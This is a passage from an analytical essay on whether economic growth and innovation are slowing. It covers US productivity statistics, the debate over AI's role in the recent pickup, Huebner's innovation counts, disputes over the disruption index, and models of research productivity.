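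Gordon's measure is better for judging technology, because a country cannot keep raising the share of its people who work. The straight line in output per person is also weaker evidence against the low-hanging-fruit claim than it looks, since Jones himself thinks growth held steady only because research effort and schooling kept rising. Growth has also slowed to about 1.3% a year since 2007, which leaves output per person roughly 12% below where 2% growth would have taken it.

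### Output that the statistics miss

Growth may have slowed less than the statistics suggest. As Mokyr complains, GDP misses much of the value of digital products, many of which are free. RAND, an American research organisation, also notes that when a new phone is better than the old one, statisticians have to judge how much of its price pays for the improvement. If they underestimate that share, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

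Both problems are real but old. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when growth slowed, and by enough to account for the difference. Chad Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its pace during the internet boom, American output in 2015 would have been at least $3 trillion higher, or about $9,000 for every American. Published estimates of what people gain from the internet and related technologies fall far short of that.

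Syverson's other tests also count against the idea. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that made or used more digital technology. If even a modest share of the missing output belonged to the American industries that make and service this technology, they would have to have grown several times as fast as measured. Syverson also looked at national income, which might exceed measured output if firms paid people to make products and then gave the products away. Income did exceed output, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages.

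The estimate of $3 trillion in missing output treats growth during the boom years as normal. A lower benchmark would shrink both the missing output and the slowdown to be explained. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) that correcting computer hardware prices makes the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse, because the United States made more of its own hardware during the boom than afterwards.

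Mismeasurement probably explains a small part of the growth slowdown after 2004, but free websites cannot explain the slowdown in the 1970s, before the web existed. If mismeasurement did explain the slowdown, the low-hanging-fruit claim would lose one of its main pieces of evidence.

### Smaller families, ageing and services

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that invention explains only a small part of the slowdown. Output per person grew by about 2.25% a year between 1950 and 2000 and by 1.0% between 2000 and 2016. Of the 1.25 percentage points lost, he attributes about 0.8 to slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers relative to the population and their schooling and experience, and about 0.2 to the shift from goods to services. He attributes most of the rest to lower turnover, as fewer new firms displaced old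 ones and fewer people moved for work. He finds that taxes and regulation contributed little.

Smaller families first raised growth and then lowered it. When birth rates fell after the baby boom, the boomers were reaching working age and had fewer children to support. The labour force grew 2.4% to 2.9% a year throughout the 1970s (Federal Reserve, 2026). Decades later, the same fall in births left few young workers to replace the boomers as they retired.

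The move to services lowers average productivity growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If each is half of the economy, the average is 2%. As goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, schools and doctors, and once services are three-quarters of the economy, the average is 1.5%. Vollrath regards this shift, like the decision to have fewer children, as a result of success, since people buy more services when they already have most of the goods they want.

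Vollrath's account works well for output per person, but much less well for output per hour, which retirement barely affects directly. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.2 percentage points between 2000–07 and 2007–19. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, the skills of the workforce improved about equally fast in both periods, so skills explain almost none of the fall. TFP growth fell by 0.7 points. Most of the rest came from slower growth in capital per hour, which dropped from 3.4% a year to 1.8%. If the move to services took 0.2 points off TFP growth, very roughly half a point is left for everything else, including any shortage of good ideas.

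The half point may well be related to technology. Fernald (2014) finds that the slowdown began before the 2008 crash, which rules out the crash as its original cause. He also finds that it was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, and that housing and finance do not explain it. He concludes that productivity growth returned to about its 1973–95 pace after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from computers. This agrees with Gordon's view that the internet produced one short boom. ITIF, which attacked Gordon's forecasts in 2014, now favours a similar explanation, in which growth slows when one set of widely used technologies has been exhausted and the next has not yet matured (ITIF 2025).

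The stronger evidence for Gordon comes from the 1970s. TFP growth then dropped by about 1.6 percentage points, more than twice as much as after 2007. The labour force was growing very fast at the time, so ageing cannot be the reason. This drop doesn't show up in Vollrath's comparison because he averages the years before and after it. But the drop was abrupt, whereas growth should fade over decades if good ideas are gradually running out. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 roughly coincided with the drop, though economists still disagree about how much they mattered.

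A slowdown caused by retirement or smaller families is not evidence that ideas have become scarce. Like most of Gordon's headwinds, it would matter much less if machines did most of the work. The shift to services could still matter even then, because if machines were good at making goods but poor at nursing, the economy's average growth would depend on how fast nursing improved.

### The pickup since 2019

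The latest official figures for US productivity are fairly good. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output rising at 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release of 5 November (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gain over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

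That comparison is sensitive to the starting point because the pandemic distorted several years. The yearly index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, was 111.7 in 2021, 109.9 in 2022 and 118.4 in 2025. Growth was about 2.5% a year measured from 2022, but 1.5% measured from 2021, the same as before the pandemic. The average since the end of 2019 is safer than either because it starts before the distortion.

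The pace of productivity growth before the pandemic is also disputed, with estimates for the 2010s ranging from 1.1% to 1.5% a year. The higher figure usually covers 2007 to 2019, from one business-cycle peak to the next. Growth of 1.5% a year over those twelve years adds up to about 18%. If growth from 2010 to 2019 was 1.1% a year, those nine years contributed about 10%, which leaves 8% for the first three years, or 2.7% a year. Productivity rose quickly in those three years because firms were cutting workers faster than their output fell, and figures that start in 2010 leave this out. The 1.5% figure is the conventional one, but 1.1% is probably a better guide to how fast technology was improving, because layoffs in a recession can raise output per hour without any new technology. The recent pickup is 0.7 percentage points measured against the higher figure and 1.1 points against the lower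 one. Figures for the whole economy, which Gordon often uses, are lower still, because statisticians measure much of the government's output by what it costs to produce.

In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an online review of the evidence, had found no effect of AI in the national figures but changed its position after the revision. However, the count of hours would also fall if employers' reports were missing some workers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* raises this possibility for unauthorised immigrants who have dropped out of the records but are still working. If statisticians missed an extra 1% of hours each year, they would overstate annual productivity growth by about a percentage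 point.

### Whether AI explains the pickup

In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy, so he doubts that AI started it. The timing better fits the unusual rates at which people were changing jobs and founding businesses as the pandemic eased. He thinks AI could be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. Ten years of it would leave output per person about 7% higher than otherwise. The increase in annual growth is smaller than the 1 to 1.5 points that earlier technologies of this kind added for a decade or two.

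Syverson also finds that productivity tended to pick up more in sectors that use AI heavily, such as finance and information, than in those that use it little, such as construction and restaurants, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since it improved a lot while using little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though he warns against dropping an inconvenient case from so small a sample. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed similarly find that industries that had adopted more AI improved faster, but that adoption explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a few industries.

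In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a less favourable reading. He argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and that letting this surplus shrink later raised output per hour without new technology. He finds that output has grown about as fast since 2022 as it did in 2013–19, while annual growth in labour input has been 1.3 percentage points lower. Growth in capital input has also fallen, which would be unexpected if firms were replacing workers with machines.

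Luck then tests the two explanations across industries. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers in 2021 cut back most afterwards. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted which industries cut back or which became more productive. He also notes that output grew by about 5% a year in the boom of 1995–2000, while hours rose, whereas the recent productivity gains have come from slow growth in hours.

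This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the pickup through 2024, the last year with detailed industry figures, but it is weaker evidence for the period since. Firms can shed surplus workers only once, so the effect should fade, and productivity growth did slow from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. But it was still 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it is increasingly implausible that this comes from firms shedding workers they kept on in 2021. Luck also overstates the case when he writes that hours are falling, since official figures show that they were flat in 2024 and grew by 0.4% in 2025. Meanwhile, AI systems have become much more capable, and Carollo and colleagues describe models that complete increasingly long software tasks, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

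Recent TFP growth has been weaker than growth in output per hour. The official series grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series includes a version that also adjusts for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment. Luck reports that this version grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, when output per hour grew by about 2.5%. At face value, this figure implies that technology contributed almost nothing that year, although one year's figure for an adjusted residual is very noisy. Over 2019–25, official TFP growth was 0.4 percentage points faster than in 2007–19, which is more than half of the improvement in labour productivity growth.

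Fortune (2026) notes that labour productivity also grew faster than TFP from about 1996, early in the internet boom. This shows that a gap between the two can precede a boom, but not that it usually does. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) points out that people recognised the 1990s boom only when it was well under way.

So far AI has mostly affected the economy through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have fared without data-centre construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that paid for imports, so it had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6%. These estimates exclude any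 gain in productivity, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large". A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise finds limited signs of a broad transformation in output and jobs, even though financial markets have reacted strongly to AI.

Governments already rely on such gains. The Congressional Budget Office expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while ageing holds back the labour supply. Luck calculates that if the recent improvement proved temporary, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

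### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Syverson, who developed the idea of this productivity J-curve with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, attributes the initial fall to investments that statisticians do not count. To use AI well, a firm has to train its staff and reorganise its work, much as manufacturers once had to rearrange their factories around electric motors. Statisticians count the wages of the people who do this as a cost, but they do not count the resulting skills and organisation as output.

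Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it moves five of them to redesigning how the others work. Output falls to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. This understates growth, because the five are producing something valuable that isn't counted. When the redesign is finished, the firm makes 110 units with its 100 workers. Part of the improvement is a return on the earlier investment, but since nobody recorded that investment, all of it looks like a gain in efficiency, and measured growth is too high.

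For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade, and that the total error could exceed 10% of productivity. A few years of disappointing figures are therefore weak evidence that AI does little. But unless someone measures the hidden investment separately, the same reasoning could excuse almost any disappointment. It also fits the present poorly, because measured productivity growth has risen. If AI is now in its early dip, some other cause must be outweighing it.

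The J-curve applies to computers too. Growth before 1996 may have looked weak partly because investment in learning to use them went uncounted, and part of the boom afterwards may have been the return on that investment. If so, the boom was less impressive than it looked, and the slowdown after 2004 was less of a decline.

### The bet, and Gordon's forecasts so far

Brynjolfsson made his bet with Gordon because he believed the J-curve would turn upwards this decade. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the exact terms, which apply the 1.8% threshold to average productivity growth in private business outside farming from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

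By the third quarter of 2026, 6.75 of the ten years had passed, with average growth of 2.2%. So

growth needed from here = (10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1.0% a year.

To win the bet, Gordon now needs productivity growth to average less than about 1% until the end of 2029, which is slower than in any period in the table above. A recession or another data revision might make that happen. Before March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was reporting an average of 2.0%, and on that figure he would have needed growth below 1.4%, close to the ordinary pace of the 2010s. Brynjolfsson is the clear favourite, but the bet concerns output per hour whatever its cause, so he could win because firms shed surplus workers in 2023. A win would also be little evidence for explosive growth, since the bet's threshold of 1.8% is below the average since 1947.

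Gordon's longer forecasts have done better than the bet. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century with a View of the Future* (2010), he predicted that output per person would grow by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2027, which he called the slowest growth over any two decades since George Washington became president. Growth up to 2025 was about 1.3% a year, so even this forecast, from the best-known pessimist about American growth, was slightly too high. Growth would have to exceed 3% in both 2026 and 2027 to reach it.

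Gordon then overcorrected. In 2014 he forecast that US output per person would grow by 0.9% a year from 2007 to 2032, or about 25% in total. It had already grown by about that much by 2025, so the forecast will be right only if output per person is no higher in 2032 than it was in 2025. He was right that retirement would hold down hours worked per person, but he didn't foresee the faster growth in output per hour after 2019, whose cause is still disputed.

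## Whether innovations per person are falling

Productivity statistics reflect more than invention, so some researchers count inventions directly. They take a list of important innovations, count how many appeared in each period, and divide by the population at the time. In the best-known count, the rate peaked in 1873. In a much larger count from July 2026, the American rate was still rising at the end of the twentieth century.

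The result depends heavily on the list of innovations used. Most lists give every entry equal weight, so the transistor counts for no more than a minor refinement. They also tend to have too few recent entries, because it can take decades to see which inventions mattered. The choice of population also matters. Most of the world's population growth since 1900 has been in countries that produce few inventions, so dividing by world population gives a steeper fall than dividing by the population of the countries where inventors work.

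### Huebner's peak in 1873

The 1873 figure comes from Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took the 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a chronology of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by world population.

Huebner then compared two models. If technology has no limit, each invention helps people make others, so the average person should become ever more inventive. If there is a limit, innovations per person should follow a bell curve, rising until people have made half of the possible inventions and then falling towards zero. He meant an economic limit, beyond which inventions are physically possible but not worth the cost. His example was a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic.

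A growing population uses up the possible inventions faster, so he adjusted the bell curve for population. The version that best fitted his data was

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²),

where r is the number of events a year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people. By the time of the study the rate was down to seven, about the same as in 1600, according to Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a New Scientist article about the work.

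Multiplying r by P gives the total number of events in each year. Huebner added these up over all time and called the sum the economic limit of technology. By this estimate, people had reached 85% of the limit by 2004, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. If 7,198 events are 85% of the total, only about 1,300 important developments remained.

He thought these estimates were cautious because many recent entries in the chronology were small improvements, including 37 separate events from space shuttle missions. He also checked the number of patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, which avoids counting people in poor countries. That rate peaked in 1916. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reports that it had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

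The decline in Huebner's data is real, but it doesn't show that technology has a limit. If people made 40 important innovations every year forever, there would be no limit, yet innovations per person would fall whenever the population grew. His two models leave out this possibility. The 85% estimate is even less reliable, because it depends on the shape of the curve he chose. A bell curve falls much as it rose, so his placement of the peak almost entirely determined how much was left to discover. A curve with a long, slow tail could also fit the decline so far and leave most inventions still to come.

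### The replies, and how the projections fared

In one of several replies Adler collected, the inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary. This is a fair complaint about any one chronology, but others give similar results. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites correlations of about 0.85 between Huebner's series and two others, one from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and one from Charles Murray's survey of human accomplishment. The compilers of such books may share the same blind spots, though, and dividing different series by the same growing population tends to make them move together.

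Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. He noted that some of these had grown exponentially and others had not. Measuring capabilities avoids judging which events were important, but it still requires deciding how much a faster computer matters compared with a faster aeroplane.

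The futurist John Smart argued that much progress is now hard to see. A modern car looks a lot like an older one, but a lot of computing goes into designing and building it. Huebner answered that if historians of technology do not notice a development, it is probably minor. Each unnoticed improvement may be minor, but thousands of them can add up to a large gain in productivity, even if none deserves an entry in a chronology.

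Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist, agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last, but he thought the rate of change was at its peak in 2005, more than a century after Huebner's date. He expected the decline to be as long and gradual as the climb, which put the share of change still to come at 50%, compared with Huebner's 15%. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, a published comment, Modis (2005) describes Huebner's claim as being about the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That share can fall simply because populations grow fastest in places with few laboratories.

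Nobody can check whether technology reached 90% of its limit in 2018, because nobody can observe the limit. Huebner's projection for 2024 is more concrete. His curve falls that year below three events per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He said he was not predicting a new Dark Age, since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total. With about eight billion people, his threshold comes to roughly 24 events in the year. A list detailed enough to give shuttle missions their own entries would easily include more than 24 events from 2024, so this projection was probably wrong.

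Patents are easier to check, and they have not followed a bell curve. Smart noted in 2005 that, on the latest figures, patents per person had already returned to 95% of their old peak. By 2019 Americans were receiving about 500 patents a year per million people, compared with about 400 at the peak. This rise is weak evidence that Americans have become more inventive, because changes in the law have made patents easier to obtain and more valuable. The fall between 1916 and 1985 is also weak evidence of a decline in inventiveness.

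### A larger count from Wikipedia

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, built a list more than seven times as long. They used language models to find the English Wikipedia articles that describe technological innovations and to record when and where each innovation first worked. After removing duplicates, fictional devices and proposals that never worked, they had 54,079 innovations up to 1999. They stopped at that year because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover later innovations.

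They then counted each country's innovations over the preceding 50 years and divided the total by its population. The American rate has risen steadily for more than two centuries. Britain's was extraordinarily high during and after the first industrial revolution but has stagnated since. Germany's declined after the 1930s and France's after the Second World War. The results for the United States contradict Huebner's patent data, in which the rate halved between the First World War and 1985.

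| | Huebner's list | The Wikipedia list |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 7,198 events in science and technology | 54,079 innovations, nearly all technological |
| Who chose the entries | Two authors writing a book | Volunteer editors, then language models |
| Last year covered | 2003 | 1999 |
| Divided by | World population | Population of each country or continent |
| Likely bias over time | Too few recent entries, because their importance was not yet clear and the book had limited space | Too many recent entries, because editors know more about recent products |

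The two lists are probably biased in opposite directions. A book has limited space, and its authors may raise their standards for periods with many innovations. Wikipedia has no such limit, and it is more likely to have an article on an obscure computer from 1985 than on an equally obscure loom from 1885.

Buera and colleagues checked their list of Wikipedia innovations against patent applications from 1970 to 1999. Countries with many patents per person also had many innovations per person on the list, and English-speaking countries did not have systematically more than expected from their patents. This supports using the list to compare countries. To measure a trend, however, Wikipedia must also cover the 1980s as thoroughly as the 1880s, which this check cannot show.

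Wikipedia may cover recent inventions better than older ones, which should have raised the later figures for all four countries. The figures for Britain, Germany and France stagnated or fell anyway, so the findings for Europe are more reliable than the finding for the United States, where the rise could be partly an effect of better coverage.

The European decline is also poor evidence that the world was running out of ideas. German and American inventors were searching for the same undiscovered technologies, so a general shortage should have slowed both. War, emigration and the pull of American universities and firms more likely explain why innovation fell in Europe while it rose in America.

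In *Are 'Flow of Ideas' and 'Research Productivity' in secular decline?*, Cauwels and Sornette (2020) built two indices of scientific knowledge for 1750 to 1988. One began falling in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1950s. Published peaks now include 1873, 1916 and the decades after 1950, and one series was still rising in 1999, so it is hard to have much confidence in any particular date.

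### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Another group of researchers look at how much each new discovery changes its field, instead of how many there are. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which is short for consolidation and disruption. The idea is that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it drew on. The index is

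CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. It runs from −1 for work that purely consolidates to 1 for work that purely disrupts.

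Park and colleagues used citations from the first five years after publication to score how disruptive papers and patents were. The average score for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For medical patents it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance".

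The authors doubted that the reason was a shortage of easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at the same pace. They thought reliance on a narrower range of earlier work was a more likely explanation. However, a fault in the data would also produce a similar fall in every field.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found such a fault. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score from the original charts of the score distribution, but they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank a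 lot for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents whose records listed no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had drawn their sample from SciSciNet, a free database, whereas the original study used Web of Science, a subscription database. Of the 100 papers in the sample, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. About a fifth of the critics' data was not research but items such as editorials, obituaries and the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Park and his colleagues also defended keeping genuine papers without references, since some important work, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, had no predecessors to cite.

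This reply deals well with the sample but less well with the rest, because the decline in the Web of Science data also nearly vanished when the critics dropped papers with a perfect score. A better test keeps those papers and adjusts for the absence of references. When Park and colleagues ran this test on their own data with the critics' statistical model, the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, too much to be due to chance.

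They call this a large decline because it is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the original averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so only about a fifth of the original decline remains. Missing references account for only part of the difference, because the model also adjusts for other changes in how researchers cite.

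Nature published versions of both arguments on 12 August 2026. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, although the title of their published article says only that faults in the data "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that a large decline remains. The Economist, which had reported the original finding in 2023, now considers the question unsettled. The two sides' numbers are closer than their announcements suggest. Papers have probably become less disruptive by this measure, but by much less than the 2023 study suggested.

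The evidence from patents is weaker. The original data omitted citations to patents granted before 1976, so a patent from 1980 that drew mainly on older inventions seemed to have few predecessors. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, give the example of a patent that cited 13 others, all granted before 1976, and was therefore counted as citing none. When they restored the missing citations, the average index for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, which removed 88% of the decline. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents has more than doubled since 1980.

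Other critics question the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that it falls automatically as the literature grows. Later authors have many more chances to cite one of a paper's references if it lists 50 than if it lists ten, which raises B and R even if the paper is just as original. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index measures citation habits and takes no account of what a paper contains.

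Park and his co-authors have since helped to compile an inventory of 105 studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large majority find a decline, including some that do not use citations. One study of the wording of American patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car models, Brazilian music and Japanese woodblock prints. The inventory makes it less likely that the whole trend is a database error, but many of the studies apply the same kind of index to overlapping data, so they provide far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. Among the exceptions, one study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found a decline in AI patents.

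Even an undisputed decline in the index would be weak evidence about economic growth, because the index does not measure how useful a discovery is. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure won a Nobel Prize but scores −0.22, because researchers kept citing the earlier theorem it built on. The average score can also fall without any drop in the number of breakthroughs. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers soared.

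### Innovations per person and innovations in total

A constant number of breakthroughs matters because people can share ideas. If twice as many people share a loaf, each gets half as much bread, but a better way of baking is just as useful to each of them. The economist Beth Webster (2017) writes that a single good idea can potentially be applied across a whole production system. Everyone's productivity therefore rises with the total number of new ideas and how much each one adds, rather than with the number of ideas per person.

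In the following example, a few countries do all the inventing and each innovation raises output per person everywhere by 0.05%.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the inventing countries | 0.2 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Population of all other countries | 0.8 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Innovations a year | 20 | 48 |
| Innovations per billion people in the world | 20 | 12 |
| Innovations per billion people in the inventing countries | 100 | 120 |
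| Growth of output per person | 1.0% | 2.4% |

In this example, total innovation and growth have both more than doubled, and people in the inventing countries have become more inventive, yet Huebner's measure, innovations per person, has fallen by 40%. The example exaggerates, but real innovation is also concentrated in a few countries. Buera and colleagues find that over the past three centuries one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's population, have produced half of the world's innovations.

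They also find plenty of evidence that ideas spread. Australia, Canada and Spain became rich with few innovations of their own. Output per person grew about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China between 1950 and 2000, largely with technology from elsewhere. But the spread of ideas is far from automatic. In their model, obstacles to adopting foreign technology explain nearly nine-tenths of the differences in output per person between countries by 1900. Growth in the leading economy, though, depends more on the number of new ideas than on the number per person.

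Huebner noted that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. On his fitted curve, the total rises from about 20 a year in 1873 to about 40 around 1980, because population grew faster than the rate per person fell. American output per person, however, grew no faster in the 1980s than in the late nineteenth century. Either the average innovation on the list added less to growth than before, or the list is a poor guide to growth. We cannot tell which from a count that gives every entry equal weight. A better test of whether ideas are getting harder to find is to compare innovations with the number of researchers or with research spending, instead of with the whole population.

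The rate per person matters more once population growth slows. On Huebner's curve, the total number of innovations per year also falls after about 1980, to about 34 by 2004, because population growth no longer makes up for the lower rate. If he was right about the rate, an economy that depends on human inventors should produce fewer new ideas as the world's population levels off.

This need not hold for an economy in which machines do the inventing. Huebner's second explanation for his results is that people may be reaching the limits of the human brain instead of the limits of technology. He thought people already received more information than they could process, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again. His data cannot separate the two explanations, since both predict a fall in innovations per person, but the difference matters because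 a limit of the brain would not constrain machines. His economic limit could also change, because he defined it by what is worth the cost. Machines that made research or construction much cheaper would raise that limit and might make his canal worth digging.

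## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If the easiest discoveries come first, each advance in technology should take more research than the last. Economists test this by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If technology grows by 1% a year with 1,000 researchers and still grows by 1% with 2,000, research productivity has halved.

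The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms were getting more patents per dollar of research than in the 1970s. Both findings can be true because they concern different things.

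### Percentage growth per researcher

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, whereas ordinary productivity is the quantity of output per worker. A factory that makes ten cars per worker every year has constant productivity. But if a laboratory with a fixed number of researchers makes an equally large improvement every year, its research productivity falls, because each improvement is a smaller percentage of what already exists.

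The choice of measure matters a lot for computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 it rose roughly three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so the average researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors by the end. But research productivity, measured as percentage growth relative to research effort, fell by a factor of 18, because it took 18 times the effort to keep chips improving by the same 35% a year.

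In the 2017 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate question would be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for forecasting growth, but an 18-fold fall in research productivity does not mean that researchers achieve an eighteenth as much as they used to.

### How fast research has to grow

Economists often write the growth of technology as

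growth of technology = (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(−β).

Research effort is the effective number of researchers, and the technology level is usually TFP, measured in units that make the equation balance. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is less than 1, growth less than doubles, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

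The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly returns to research diminish as technology advances. Paul Romer, in the 1990 model for which he later won a Nobel Prize, in effect assumed that β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 1, research productivity halves whenever technology doubles. If β is 3.1, a common estimate for the American economy, research productivity falls by a factor of more than eight with each doubling.

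Economists call a model with a positive β semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it, usually population growth. To find that rate, suppose research effort grows by n a year and technology by g. The first term on the right of the equation then grows by λn a year, while the second shrinks by βg. Growth is steady when the two cancel out:

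λn = βg, so g = λn/β.

If technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the extra researchers can make up for, and growth slows to that rate. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, research effort must grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing at 1% a year. At that rate, research effort doubles about every 22 years and grows more than twentyfold in a century.

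If research effort stopped rising, growth would slow but never stop. Starting from 1% a year, it would take 32 years to fall to 0.5% and another 32 to fall to a third of a percent. A one-off doubling of the number of researchers would double growth at first, but growth would then gradually return to its old rate, leaving technology about 25% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

The choice of λ makes little difference to long-run forecasts, because economists estimate β from past growth in research and technology. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the estimate of β from the same data falls from about 3.1 to about 2.3, and the ratio λ/β stays the same. The choice matters more for a sudden surge in research. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers would raise growth by only about 70% at first.

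There are good reasons to expect β to be positive. In the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023), Charles Jones discusses models in which research is a random search and only a new record counts as progress. After 1,000 random attempts, the next one has about a one in 1,000 chance of beating all the others. Bloom and colleagues also cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, because they have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Machines would face the same odds in a random search, but they might avoid much of the burden of learning if one machine could copy what another had learned.

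### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If skilled workers earn $100,000, a budget of $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if some of it pays for equipment. A less talented researcher, who earns less, counts for less. They then compare this effort with the growth of whatever the research was meant to improve.

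"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" examines both narrow fields and the whole economy because either could mislead on its own. Research productivity might seem to fall across the economy only because firms spread their researchers over more and more products. It might fall in a single field because that field is mature, while new fields keep opening up elsewhere. A fall at both levels is much harder to dismiss.

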